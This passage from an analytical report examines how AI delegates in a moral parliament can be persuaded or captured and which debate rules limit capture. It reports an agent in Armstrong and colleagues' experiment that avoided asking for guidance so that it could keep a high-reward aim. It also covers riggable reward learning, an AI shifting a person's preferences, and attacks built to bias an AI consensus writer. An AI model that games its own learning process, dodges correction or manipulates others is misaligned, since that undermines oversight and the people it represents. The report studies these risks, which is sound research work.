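The count is 50 to 25 to 25 in every case, but the chair's response should differ. After the invented deadline, she might punish A's advocates but let A keep the votes. After the debate with ten arguments against four, nobody deserves punishment, but B has a good claim to its delegates.

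A gain can also be partly capture. Suppose A's advocates win over 20 delegates through skill, and 12 of the 20 principals would accept A's reasons. The other eight delegates are captured, but A would still have won by 42 votes to 33 if those eight had stayed with B. If only five principals would accept A's reasons, 15 delegates are captured, and B would have won by 40 to 35 had it kept them.

### Three demands

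A designer might want a debate to have three properties: openness, accountability and skill-neutrality. Openness means that arguments can change a delegate's values. Accountability means that a delegate can't act on a new aim that its principal would refuse if suitably informed. Skill-neutrality means that a view's influence doesn't depend on how skilled its advocates are.

Any two of openness, skill-neutrality and accountability are fairly easy to combine. Freezing every delegate's values makes the parliament skill-neutral and accountable but not open. If a neutral clerk reads out all the arguments and the delegates adopt whatever they find convincing, the parliament is open and skill-neutral but not accountable. Ordinary debate with a veto for the principals is open and accountable, but it favors good speakers.

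All three conflict unless an argument's effect can be separated from who presents it. (This is the report's own informal reasoning, not a published theorem.) In an open parliament, the farmer's delegate will change its aim after hearing some things and not others. What it hears depends on the advocates, who decide which arguments to look for and how to put them. If a gifted advocate would convert the delegate and a clumsy one wouldn't, the parliament isn't skill-neutral.

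The farmer's veto doesn't solve this, because she can only refuse changes that somebody has persuaded her delegate to make. Suppose she would accept either the case for turning the valley into forest or the case for turning it into a lake, whichever she heard first. Only the forest's advocate manages to explain the case to her delegate. The delegate switches to the forest, the farmer approves, and the lake loses because its advocate failed to explain it.

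The conflict disappears if an argument has the same effect whoever presents it and every advocate can find the same arguments. Both conditions are necessary. If the lake's advocate never thinks of its best argument, it doesn't help that the argument would have worked no matter who presented it.

### Whether skill should count

The forest's win over the lake isn't capture, because the farmer accepts the reasons for the forest. Skill-neutrality is therefore stricter than a ban on capture, and it may be too strict. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), distinguishes a person's impact, the difference their own vote makes, from their influence, which includes the votes they win from others. A moral parliament fixes each view's impact when it allots the seats, but it doesn't fix the view's influence.

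Dworkin thinks equal influence is a bad ideal. Even if everyone had a fair share of money, some people would have more influence because they had studied harder or led admirable lives, and he doesn't think this needs correcting. He also thinks that people who hold back for fear of having too much influence are no longer simply arguing for what they think is right. Estlund, in *Political Quality*, similarly argues for accepting unequal political input if this increases the total input, because he thinks better decisions are worth the inequality.

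These arguments are good reasons to let a clever advocate find something others missed, but they apply less well to delegates than to citizens. Dworkin objects to a Rockefeller's influence because it comes from an unjust share of money. A delegate that wins because its designer gave it faster hardware is more like Rockefeller than like someone who studied hard. And if the farmer's values lost only because her delegate was slow, her side can't treat a good decision for the whole assembly as its own success. A more reasonable demand is that skill help a view only by bringing out reasons the losing principals would accept.

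### The better argument

Jürgen Habermas wanted the rules of discussion to exclude every influence except the "unforced force of the better argument". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of these rules. Anyone able to speak may take part, introduce or question any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop them. Speakers must also be sincere and, when asked, must either justify what they say or explain why they won't.

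A debate could follow all these rules and still end in capture. Habermas's rules give everyone equal permission to speak, but they don't make everyone equally able to speak well. B's advocates, for example, were free to present their six missing arguments but didn't think of them in time.

Habermas also held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in such a discussion. This resembles accountability, except that he wants the people affected to take part themselves. Since they can't all attend, he has to let speakers imagine themselves in the absent people's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this nearly removes the difference between a real dialogue and one person reasoning alone. A designer who could reliably work out the better argument alone wouldn't need advocates, and so wouldn't have to worry about their skill.

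*A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (Chung and Duggan, 2019) describes a debate in which each argument is just a ranking of all the possible positions, so eloquence makes no difference. Two opponents with opposite preferences choose from the same set of arguments. If the number of arguments is odd, the debate always ends at the same compromise, wherever it starts. That compromise is the middle one of the arguments' top-ranked positions, ordered from one opponent's best to the other's.

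Suppose the farmer and the conservationist are debating how many of the valley's 100 hectares should become forest, and five arguments favour 0, 20, 30, 80 and 100 hectares respectively. The debate ends at 30. But if nobody has thought of the arguments for 0 and 20, the debate ends at 80. The farmer loses 50 hectares because her side failed to find two arguments, even though neither side could gain anything by speaking well.

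### Swapping the advocates

One way to check for capture is to make the advocates switch sides. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) do this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* when they measure how persuasive a language model is. Each debater argues for both answers, and the researchers average the results because some answers are easier to defend.

A chair could use the same method to find out how much of A's gain came from its advocates. If the delegates are software, she can restore all 100 to their state before the debate and run it again with A's advocates arguing for B and B's arguing for A. Suppose that B now gains eight delegates from A. The average gain for A over the two debates is

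(20 − 8) ÷ 2 = 6

With six converts, A would have 36 delegates and B would win with 39. If skill helps both sides equally, A's case is slightly more persuasive than B's, and A won the other 14 seats because it had better advocates.

Such large differences in skill are plausible. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

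Changing sides may also change how well an advocate argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recorded four language models' opinions on 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral, before having the models debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better. B's advocates might therefore argue A's case less persuasively than neutral speakers would, and they also have an obvious motive to argue it badly.

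Advocates who change sides may also use different arguments. To keep the content fixed, the chair could have a neutral speaker read out both sides' original speeches. If A still gains 20 delegates, its advocates' delivery made no difference. But the speeches contain only the arguments their writers found, so if A's side found ten and B's found four, that imbalance would remain. The chair could let A's advocates look for arguments for B as well, which would probably turn up some of the missing six, but she still wouldn't know what both sides had overlooked.

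Even a perfect swap wouldn't show that A deserved the six seats it gained on average. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) reports debates in which AI systems argued each motion twice, swapping sides. When both sides argued reasonably well, the human audience relied more on its own beliefs about the motion than on the debaters' strategies. A's six seats might therefore reflect what the delegates already believed. They might also reflect that a systematic theory is easier to defend, whoever argues for it.

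A better measure of content doesn't remove this problem. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) predicted the winners of 118 formal debates with 74% accuracy from content and style together, compared with 66% from linguistic features alone. They found that the winning sides used stronger arguments, but "strength" in their model means power to persuade an audience, which an appeal to a common prejudice can also have. The chair therefore still needs to ask B's principals whether they accept A's reasons.

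### Learning that nobody can rig

The nearest formal results concern an AI agent that has to learn its goal while it is already acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such an agent may steer itself towards a goal that is easy to achieve. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the parent's answer. The child finds it much easier to succeed as a banker.

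Let π be the agent's policy, or plan for choosing actions, and let *h* be a complete record of what it does and observes. Each record gives a probability to every possible aim *R*, and *e*(*h*) is the average of those aims, weighted by their probabilities. The learning process is unriggable if

Σₕ P(*h* | π) × *e*(*h*) is the same for every policy π

No plan can change the result that the agent should expect. This has to hold from every point in the process, not only at the start.

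A process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(*R* | *μ*), linking each aim *R* to each possible world *μ*, such that

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_*μ* P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*)

In words, the right aim depends only on facts that the agent can't change, and its actions just help it discover what those facts are. Whether the child's process meets these conditions depends on how the parents would answer:

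| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker" and father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, that choice still determines the child's career, so the career doesn't depend on the facts alone. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average results if we allow a large enough set of possible worlds.

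Unriggability alone does not prevent trickery. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent's aim is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its aim. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will want White to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its aim, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

### What carries over to delegates

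By these definitions, a debate is riggable if A can expect more seats by sending better advocates. A delegate with an uninfluenceable way of learning its values would be skill-neutral. It could also be open and accountable if it was trying to learn what the farmer would conclude after a full and fair hearing. This is one way to separate an argument's effect from whoever presents it, but somebody has to decide what a fair hearing would include.

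Armstrong and colleagues can make any process uninfluenceable by replacing its actual result with a hypothetical one. An agent that has to follow the instructions that will be in an envelope in an hour can write them itself. But it gains nothing by writing any if it has to follow the instructions that would have been there had nobody switched it on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar method, in which the agent follows the instructions it would have received if it had acted on a fixed, safe policy.

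The farmer's delegate could likewise adopt the values she would have if A's advocates had never spoken. That would protect her from their persuasive skill, but she would also miss their good arguments. The designer could instead imagine her hearing every view from a neutral clerk. Her delegate's values would then depend on the clerk's skill, but that skill would be the same for every view.

An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues suggests a risk in holding delegates accountable. A simulated agent could collect money, worth ten points if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth one point if it should be a doctor. It lost 0.1 points for each step. The agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its learning process treated the two aims as equally likely. It therefore took the money without asking, for an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Judged by the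 aim its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1. A delegate that must adopt the farmer's answer on hearing it may also find reasons not to ask.

The formal conditions don't guarantee fair votes, because a slight change in belief can suddenly change a vote. The beliefs of the judge who faced the prosecutor were uninfluenceable and impossible to rig, since the facts settled who was guilty. The prosecutor could still rig her verdicts, and won twice as many convictions as there were guilty defendants.

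The conditions also apply to a single agent that both learns and acts, and knows all the relevant probabilities. In a parliament, a speaker may know a good argument that the listener has never heard, and can reasonably expect to win votes with it. If unriggability meant that no speaker could ever expect this, it would rule out persuasion by good arguments as well as by clever speakers.

Accountability makes rigging harder to avoid. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. If the farmer can correct her delegate during the session, anyone who can influence her can influence the delegate too. A designer could prevent this by settling everything in advance, but then nobody could correct an unforeseen mistake.

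A designer also can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate this beforehand, but afterwards he would want the AI to keep showing him conspiracy theories. They point out that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

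Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change people's preferences, and find that all eight either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. The most cautious one allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, that rules out every action. The farmer before a conversion would likewise disagree with the farmer after it, so under this rule her delegate could never come to love the forest, even if she would have come to love it herself.

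## Rules that allow argument and limit capture

Freezing every delegate's values would stop A's advocates from converting anyone, but it would also stop the farmer's delegate from coming to love the forest in cases where the farmer herself would have. Designers have several options between freezing values and leaving persuasion unregulated. All of them block some good arguments along with the bad tactics, and a clever advocate can get around most of them.

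### Bargaining with fixed values

Under the strictest rule, each delegate registers its values before the session, and the chair counts its vote by those values whatever anyone says to it. Delegates may still trade votes and propose compromises, but A's advocates gain nothing by flattering B's delegates or by making ten arguments while B's delegates make four. A's advocates can still threaten to flood the valley, control the order of votes or lie about clams, because these tactics work even on delegates whose values never change.

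The rule also gives delegates a reason to exaggerate. If a delegate registers that it would rather lose the village school than a single hedge, other parties must offer a lot for the hedge, and nobody can easily check whether the farmer feels that way.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose something close to this rule for language models, under the name "Automated Parliaments". Each delegate has three models. A generator answers a moral question, a modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 1 by the delegate's theory. Once every other delegate has rewritten each answer, the parliament adopts the answer with the highest total score, with each delegate's score weighted by the probability of its theory.

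The generators and modifiers learn from these scores, but the evaluators learn their theories in advance. A modifier could therefore learn to please the other delegates without affecting how its own delegate judges the result. To discourage this, Ouwerx and colleagues would cut a modifier's reward for winning if its own evaluator scored the rewritten answer too low. Separating the model that negotiates from the model that judges is a good idea, though the evaluators still have to read what opponents write. Ouwerx and colleagues also worry that a modifier could simply declare the previous answer immoral and substitute its favourite.

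Only the evaluators have been tested. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT each saw 40 scored examples, then scored 20 new answers by the standards of duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Their squared errors were 57.3% lower, on average, than when the same models saw no examples and gave one score for all three theories. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because a single score can't match three different scores. No delegates argued with each other, so the test couldn't have detected capture.

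Preventing a delegate's values from changing helps only if it has the right values to begin with. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), simulated people often failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations, before anyone had much chance to influence them. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes AI personas that debated and drafted a constitution. Two of the six model families couldn't play the adversary and made cooperative proposals in that role even before the debate began. A chair who doesn't test delegates beforehand might blame a delegate's losses on its opponents' persuasion when its own designer caused them.

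Training delegates to be stubborn also has a drawback. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading models as agents for one person while somebody else pushed back. The methods it tried for increasing loyalty made agents give away less to the other side, but also made them refuse more requests they should have granted. A delegate trained never to give in might likewise turn down deals that the farmer would want.

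### Facts but not values

A looser rule, similar to one Max Harms proposed for AI systems, lets delegates change each other's beliefs but not each other's aims. Under this rule, the chair would exclude guilt trips, as well as the slaughterhouse film if everyone already knew its facts.

But an advocate may be able to win just by controlling the facts. Suppose the farmer's delegate scores keeping the farm at 10, losing it at 0, and a death in a flood downstream at −1,000. The delegate thinks keeping the farm carries a 0.5% chance of a death, so it values that option at 10 − 5 = 5 and votes for it. If an advocate convinces the delegate that the chance is 2%, the value falls to 10 − 20 = −10, and the delegate votes for the forest even though its values haven't changed. The farmer would want this if 2% is the right figure. But if the advocate chose every flood study, as the prosecutor chose the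 investigation, the rule doesn't protect her.

It seems best to allow questions about what a delegate's own theory implies, like the one about gelatine, but advocates would then phrase their values as questions. Someone who asks "Doesn't your respect for families extend to families of pigs?" might be clarifying the delegate's theory or trying to replace it.

### Changes that lapse after the vote

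If the delegates are software, the chair can save a copy of each one before a debate and restore it after the vote, so that small losses don't add up. Suppose A converts 5% of B's delegates in each debate. With restoring, B starts each debate with 45 delegates and loses two or three. Without it, B would have about 27 left after ten debates.

Restoring the delegates doesn't undo what their decision did to the valley, however, so A's advocates would save their best speech for an irreversible decision. The delegates also lose whatever they learned. One that discovered on Monday that its rule covers gelatine would vote for the desserts again on Tuesday. The chair could let restored delegates read the minutes, but a manipulative speech recorded there might convert them again. Restoring delegates is therefore most useful for a long series of small, reversible decisions.

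### Christiano on persuasion and competition

A designer could keep people apart until they have thought for themselves, instead of undoing persuasion afterwards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this in his 2021 essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. By deliberation he means working out what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He thought deliberation should leave people with views they really believe, and worried that competition pushes them towards whatever ideas spread best.

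He imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who could agree to stop competing until they know what they want. This is a lot to ask, since even economic growth might give one of them an advantage later. Or they could let AI systems earn money for them and protect them while they take their time deliberating. Once they reached a conclusion, they would tell the systems how to use the resources. What they decided to value would then depend much less on who had been winning.

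Persuasion doesn't fit into either category. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each knows things the other doesn't, and people who take a view seriously can discover good arguments for it. Contact with others also helps people stay sane. But talking also lets Bob filter what he says, mislead Alice or play on her fears. To manipulate each other, both have a reason to become smarter as fast as possible, perhaps by relying on AI systems they shouldn't trust.

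Christiano offered only partial remedies. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, possibly for a very long time, but they wouldn't learn from each other in the meantime. Each might also come back as an adversary, so they would need some way to restore trust, such as sharing details of what had happened to them or joining new communities whose origins they both trusted. They could also agree not to race ahead and not to use certain kinds of manipulation, preferably before either began to suspect the other. Christiano expected all of this to be messy, and he doubted that anyone could fully separate deliberation from competition.

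He also noticed that Alice and Bob would find it easier to promise each other respect before they knew which of them would be more powerful. Likewise, the parties in a parliament should agree on the rules of debate before they find out which of them has the best speakers.

Under separation, a community with a guaranteed share of resources can keep making mistakes about the world, a drawback that Christiano admitted was scary. Competition normally limits some bad thinking, because communities that keep making such mistakes lose ground to others. Wei Dai, whose earlier comments had inspired much of the discussion of persuasion, was more worried than Christiano. He suggested that people may reason as well as they do only because of competition. In his view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest or the fear of it. He thought that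 without such pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, because people adopt beliefs partly to impress each other.

Dai guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano saw little evidence of permanent decline, and guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. Both thought the problem was badly neglected. Christiano rated it about as important as AI alignment, but said it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. Dai complained that almost nobody was working on how to define manipulation or enforce agreements against it.

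### Separate reflection before meeting

A parliament could apply Christiano's first remedy on a small scale. Each party would spend a month preparing its case alone, and every delegate would write down its position before hearing from anyone else. The farmer's delegate would have time to find all ten of its arguments instead of four, and it wouldn't matter who spoke first in the opening round. But nobody would ask about the reed cutters or the disinherited daughters during that month, and a party could use the time to rehearse how to break the others down.

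Writing positions down may help even without the month. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) studied language models that faced a unanimous majority with a different answer. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when it couldn't. A chair could therefore show each delegate its original position throughout the debate. This might make delegates resist good arguments as well as bad ones, and the effect may be much smaller in other models.

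### What a filter would need

The chair could also use software to screen speeches for manipulation. In another discussion, Dai imagined telling an AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name until Christiano adopted some moral theory. He asked how Christiano's own AI could tell this apart from an ordinary conversation about ethics. Dai considered a filter that predicts what an unmanipulated Dai would say and flags anything unusual. He disliked the idea because it might block people who honestly changed their minds in an unexpected direction, and moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted.

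Christiano preferred to look at a message's effects rather than guess whether somebody had corrupted its sender. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to work best, an equally capable defender can predict its effect too.

A pattern across speeches may also reveal the attacker. Suppose an honest advocate's speeches favour the forest with a strength anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely. A rival drafts five such speeches each time and delivers only the strongest, which averages 0.83. One speech that strong is weak evidence of selection, because a sixth of honest speeches are at least as strong. But an honest advocate would give four in a row at least that strong only about once in 1,300 times.

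The chair can calculate this only if she knows how strong honest speeches would be. If the case for the forest is good, honest speeches for it will be strong too. Christiano conceded that the defender hasn't seen the messages the attacker rejected, and so may be unable to tell a suspiciously persuasive message from a fair report of strong evidence. He thought this mattered only when the answer depended on things that other people knew and the defender didn't. Dai mainly feared a false philosophical claim whose error neither Christiano nor his AI could detect.

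If Christiano is right, the chair needs a filter as capable as the assembly's best speaker. She could use a copy of the speaker's model, but it would need enough time to study each speech, since the speaker may have rejected a thousand drafts. Even then, it would mostly predict which way a speech will move votes, and sound arguments move votes too. When it flags a speech, she should therefore give the other side time to reply rather than delete the speech.

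### Ratification by principals

The chair could let delegates change their aims but count their votes under the old aims until their principals approved the change. The most useful form of approval here would come from the actual farmer, after an independent clerk has told her what both sides said and left out. A's advocates would then gain little by being quicker than B's delegates, but they would have a reason to try to influence the farmer instead. As one reader of Christiano's essay pointed out, if an AI does what its operator intends, those intentions become a target.

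The rule also assumes that principals will respond. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents take part in deliberations for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join debates without asking. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them one action, chosen because it might misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

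Some of the other 83 may have checked and been satisfied. But the opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own outlook was shaping the opinions, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. When someone edits an opinion, the platform also doesn't show whether they are correcting the agent or have changed their own mind, which a chair would need to know. The agents don't talk to each other directly, so the platform provides no evidence of how often one agent captures another.

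With so few responses, the result depends on whether silence counts as approval or refusal. Suppose A converts 20 of B's delegates and only 9% of their principals, about two, answer the clerk. If silence means approval, A keeps at least 18 converts and wins by about 48 to 27. If it means refusal, at most two delegates move and B wins by at least 43 to 32, even if A's arguments were excellent.

### Equal advocates and neutral restatement

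A designer could run every delegate on the same model with the same time and evidence, or have a neutral clerk restate each case at the same length. Either method would reduce the advantage of speed and eloquence. But the clerk might leave out details such as what lambing is like in March, and would give a case with two good arguments as much space as a case with ten. If every view gets one advocate, a party can gain advocates by splitting. For example, ten versions of utilitarianism would have ten advocates against one for the rule against pork.

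*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-tested AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, which was built at Google DeepMind. About five people each privately write an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The machine uses these predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements the group sees. The members rank these, criticise the winner, and then rank a new set that takes their criticisms into account. They never address each other, so an eloquent member can influence the others only through the statements the machine writes.

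The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Members preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement also rose by about eight points on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (everybody on the same side). In the first of the main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people simply read each other's opinions, so a neutral restatement can change minds that the original arguments didn't.

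Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine's statements neglected minority opinions. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Yet opinions shifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority were no more likely to move that way, which is evidence against the idea that the statements' lean caused the shift.

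None of these results measures capture, because the experiments didn't compare skilled writers with clumsy ones, or ask people whose views had shifted whether they would keep their new view after hearing what the statement had left out. In about two thirds of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their view better than their own original opinion. This is a kind of endorsement, but they gave it right after the process that had influenced them.

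A clerk meant to remove the advantage of articulate delegates can also reintroduce it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that the model that predicts rankings may misread people who struggle to express themselves or don't write standard English. They suggest that AI coaches could help these people state their views, but add that a coach that builds rapport with someone has more opportunity to manipulate them.

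Critics also object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at it. A clerk rewarded for agreement has a reason to leave out whatever divides the delegates, which could be the farmer's whole case. Low and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared ten ways of writing a group statement. The statements that agents recognised as closest to their views tended to be vague, and the agents didn't recognise the most specific one as their own.

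A participant may also attack the clerk, the model that writes the consensus statement. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested texts designed to make such a model amplify one view or erase another. It compared how often the model's statement matched the human majority when these texts were present and when they were absent. Detecting the attacks, converting opinions to a fixed format and further training greatly reduced the failures, though better detectors may lead to cleverer attacks. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing capture, but its attacks worked by deceiving the model rather than through good arguments.

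*Can AI agents make law?* comes closer to measuring the effect of the debate itself. Independent secretary models drafted one constitution from the personas' initial proposals and another from the debate, and the researchers traced how much each persona had contributed. A chair could compare drafts the same way to see how much influence A had gained, but she still wouldn't know whether A had gained it fairly.

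Even a perfectly fair clerk needs delegates who speak for their principals accurately. Jarrett and colleagues trained their digital representatives on a similar exercise, using 1,662 discussions with 2,290 participants. The models wrote only a person's criticism of the draft statement, based on that person's real opinion. When the trained models' criticisms replaced the real ones, another model predicted that approval of the final statement would fall little or not at all. Nobody knows whether the people themselves would have agreed.

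The mediator in this experiment also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, which exposes a weakness in judging representatives by whether they lead to the same outcome as the people they represent. If the mediator was going to ignore the farmer anyway, her delegate could say almost anything and still count as a good representative. The experiment also didn't test persuasion, since participants never saw each other's opinions or criticisms.

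### Disclosure and cross-examination

Rules could require speakers to declare which side they are on, reveal the evidence they hold, explain how they chose it, and then answer questions from the other parties. This would expose the three families who regret giving up farming, the single experiment that an advocate mentioned three times, and the deadline that doesn't exist. It would also expose some bluffs, because a delegate would have to explain why it wanted to close the school.

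But questioning is a skill, so this rule would help A's fast advocates as much as their tricks would. It would also favor systematic theories, whose delegates have an answer ready for every case. A dishonest speaker could hide damaging evidence by disclosing too much. If one damaging study is among 1,000 and the other side has time to read only 50, chosen at random, the chance of finding that study is 5%. The chair could reduce this problem by requiring speakers to identify the evidence most damaging to their case and penalizing them if they leave out something worse. The farmer might also not want her delegate to reveal everything it knows about her, since some of it would help an advocate pressure her.

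Asking a delegate whether it has been persuaded may not reveal much either. Ni examined the internal activity of four models that had given in to the majority and found that all of them still represented the premise behind their original answer, even when they could no longer see that answer. A chair who can inspect delegates in this way might find that some of A's 20 converts had stopped arguing without being persuaded.

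### A minimum that survives the debate

Persuasion will sometimes go wrong, so the remaining rule limits how much power a view can lose through it. Delegates may switch sides, but some of their power stays with the principals they first represented.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, recommend a guarantee of this sort for the Habermas Machine. They object that the machine's voting rule can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Suppose the machine produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the rule will choose it.

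Their alternative is the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group with a share *t* of the voters can block a proposal if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − *t* of the possible proposals to it. A group of 30% can therefore block a proposal if its members agree that 70% of the alternatives are better, with a small adjustment for borderline cases. The core contains every proposal that no group can block.

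Suppose the drafts for the valley range evenly from 0 to 100 hectares of forest. A wants as much forest as possible and B wants as little. The table shows which plans each party can block by itself before and after A converts 20 of B's delegates.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| B can block plans with | more than 55 hectares (45 delegates) | more than 75 hectares (25 delegates) |
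| A can block plans with | less than 30 hectares (30 delegates) | less than 50 hectares (50 delegates) |

If the veto moves with the delegates, the plans that neither party can block shift from 30–55 hectares to 50–75. Chooi and colleagues don't discuss converted delegates, but a designer could prevent this shift by leaving each veto with the original principals. Even if A won every argument in the assembly, it could not plant more than 55 hectares unless some of B's principals gave up their veto. This rule would also delay a good plan if the principals were slow to recognise a good argument.

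A veto gives people who want to hurt others less leverage than the imagined lottery does. If 1% of people want to punish everyone else, the other 99% can block a punishment if they all prefer more than 1% of the drafts to it. Cederborg's restriction on which preferences count may still be necessary if nearly all the drafts are punishments.

Advocates could therefore cheat by adding drafts that favour their side. Suppose there are 100 drafts, and A's advocates add another 100 with between 90 and 100 hectares of forest. B's 45 principals can then block a plan only if they prefer more than 110 of the 200 drafts to it, which limits them to blocking plans with more than about 92 hectares. To prevent this, someone neutral has to produce the drafts. Chooi and colleagues suggest a language model that all sides accept, or one that answers from the perspective of randomly chosen voters. In their tests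 on simulated preferences, ordinary voting rules sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group could easily have blocked. Statements written by language models usually did well, but did much worse when the model wasn't properly tuned to the population.

### Combining the rules

No experiment has compared these rules, so the ratings below are informal. They assume that the clerk is honest and that principals answer.

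| Rule | False or selective evidence | Repetition and framing | Threats | Control of the agenda | Greater skill or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining only | No | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
| Facts but not values | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Changes that lapse | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Separate reflection | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Ratification | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
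| Equal advocates or restatement | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
| Disclosure and questioning | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Guaranteed minimum | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Most of the rules don't address threats or control of the agenda, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens if talks fail, and have someone neutral draft the options and set the order of votes. Once this is done, the combination that seems to leave the fewest gaps is separate preparation with equal resources, open debate with disclosure and time to reply, ratification, and a minimum veto that stays with the principals.

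In the valley, both delegates would write down their positions and prepare with the same model for the same time. They could then argue about anything, including whether wild land matters for its own sake. If the farmer's delegate came to love the forest, it could say so, but it would vote for the farm until the farmer had heard the clerk's account and approved the change. These rules keep most of the openness and accountability a designer might want, but give up some skill-neutrality, because a skilled advocate may still find an argument that convinces the farmer.

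Kira needs less protection because her delegates can bargain with fixed values and address their arguments to her. The rule against pork would keep its 20 delegates unless they argued so badly that Kira herself lost confidence in the rule.

The combination is slow for people, and it depends on a clerk whom all sides have reason to influence. When a decision is irreversible, the farmer's silence should count as refusal, because she can't get her valley back by answering late. But if she never answers, her delegate will keep defending a farm she may no longer want.
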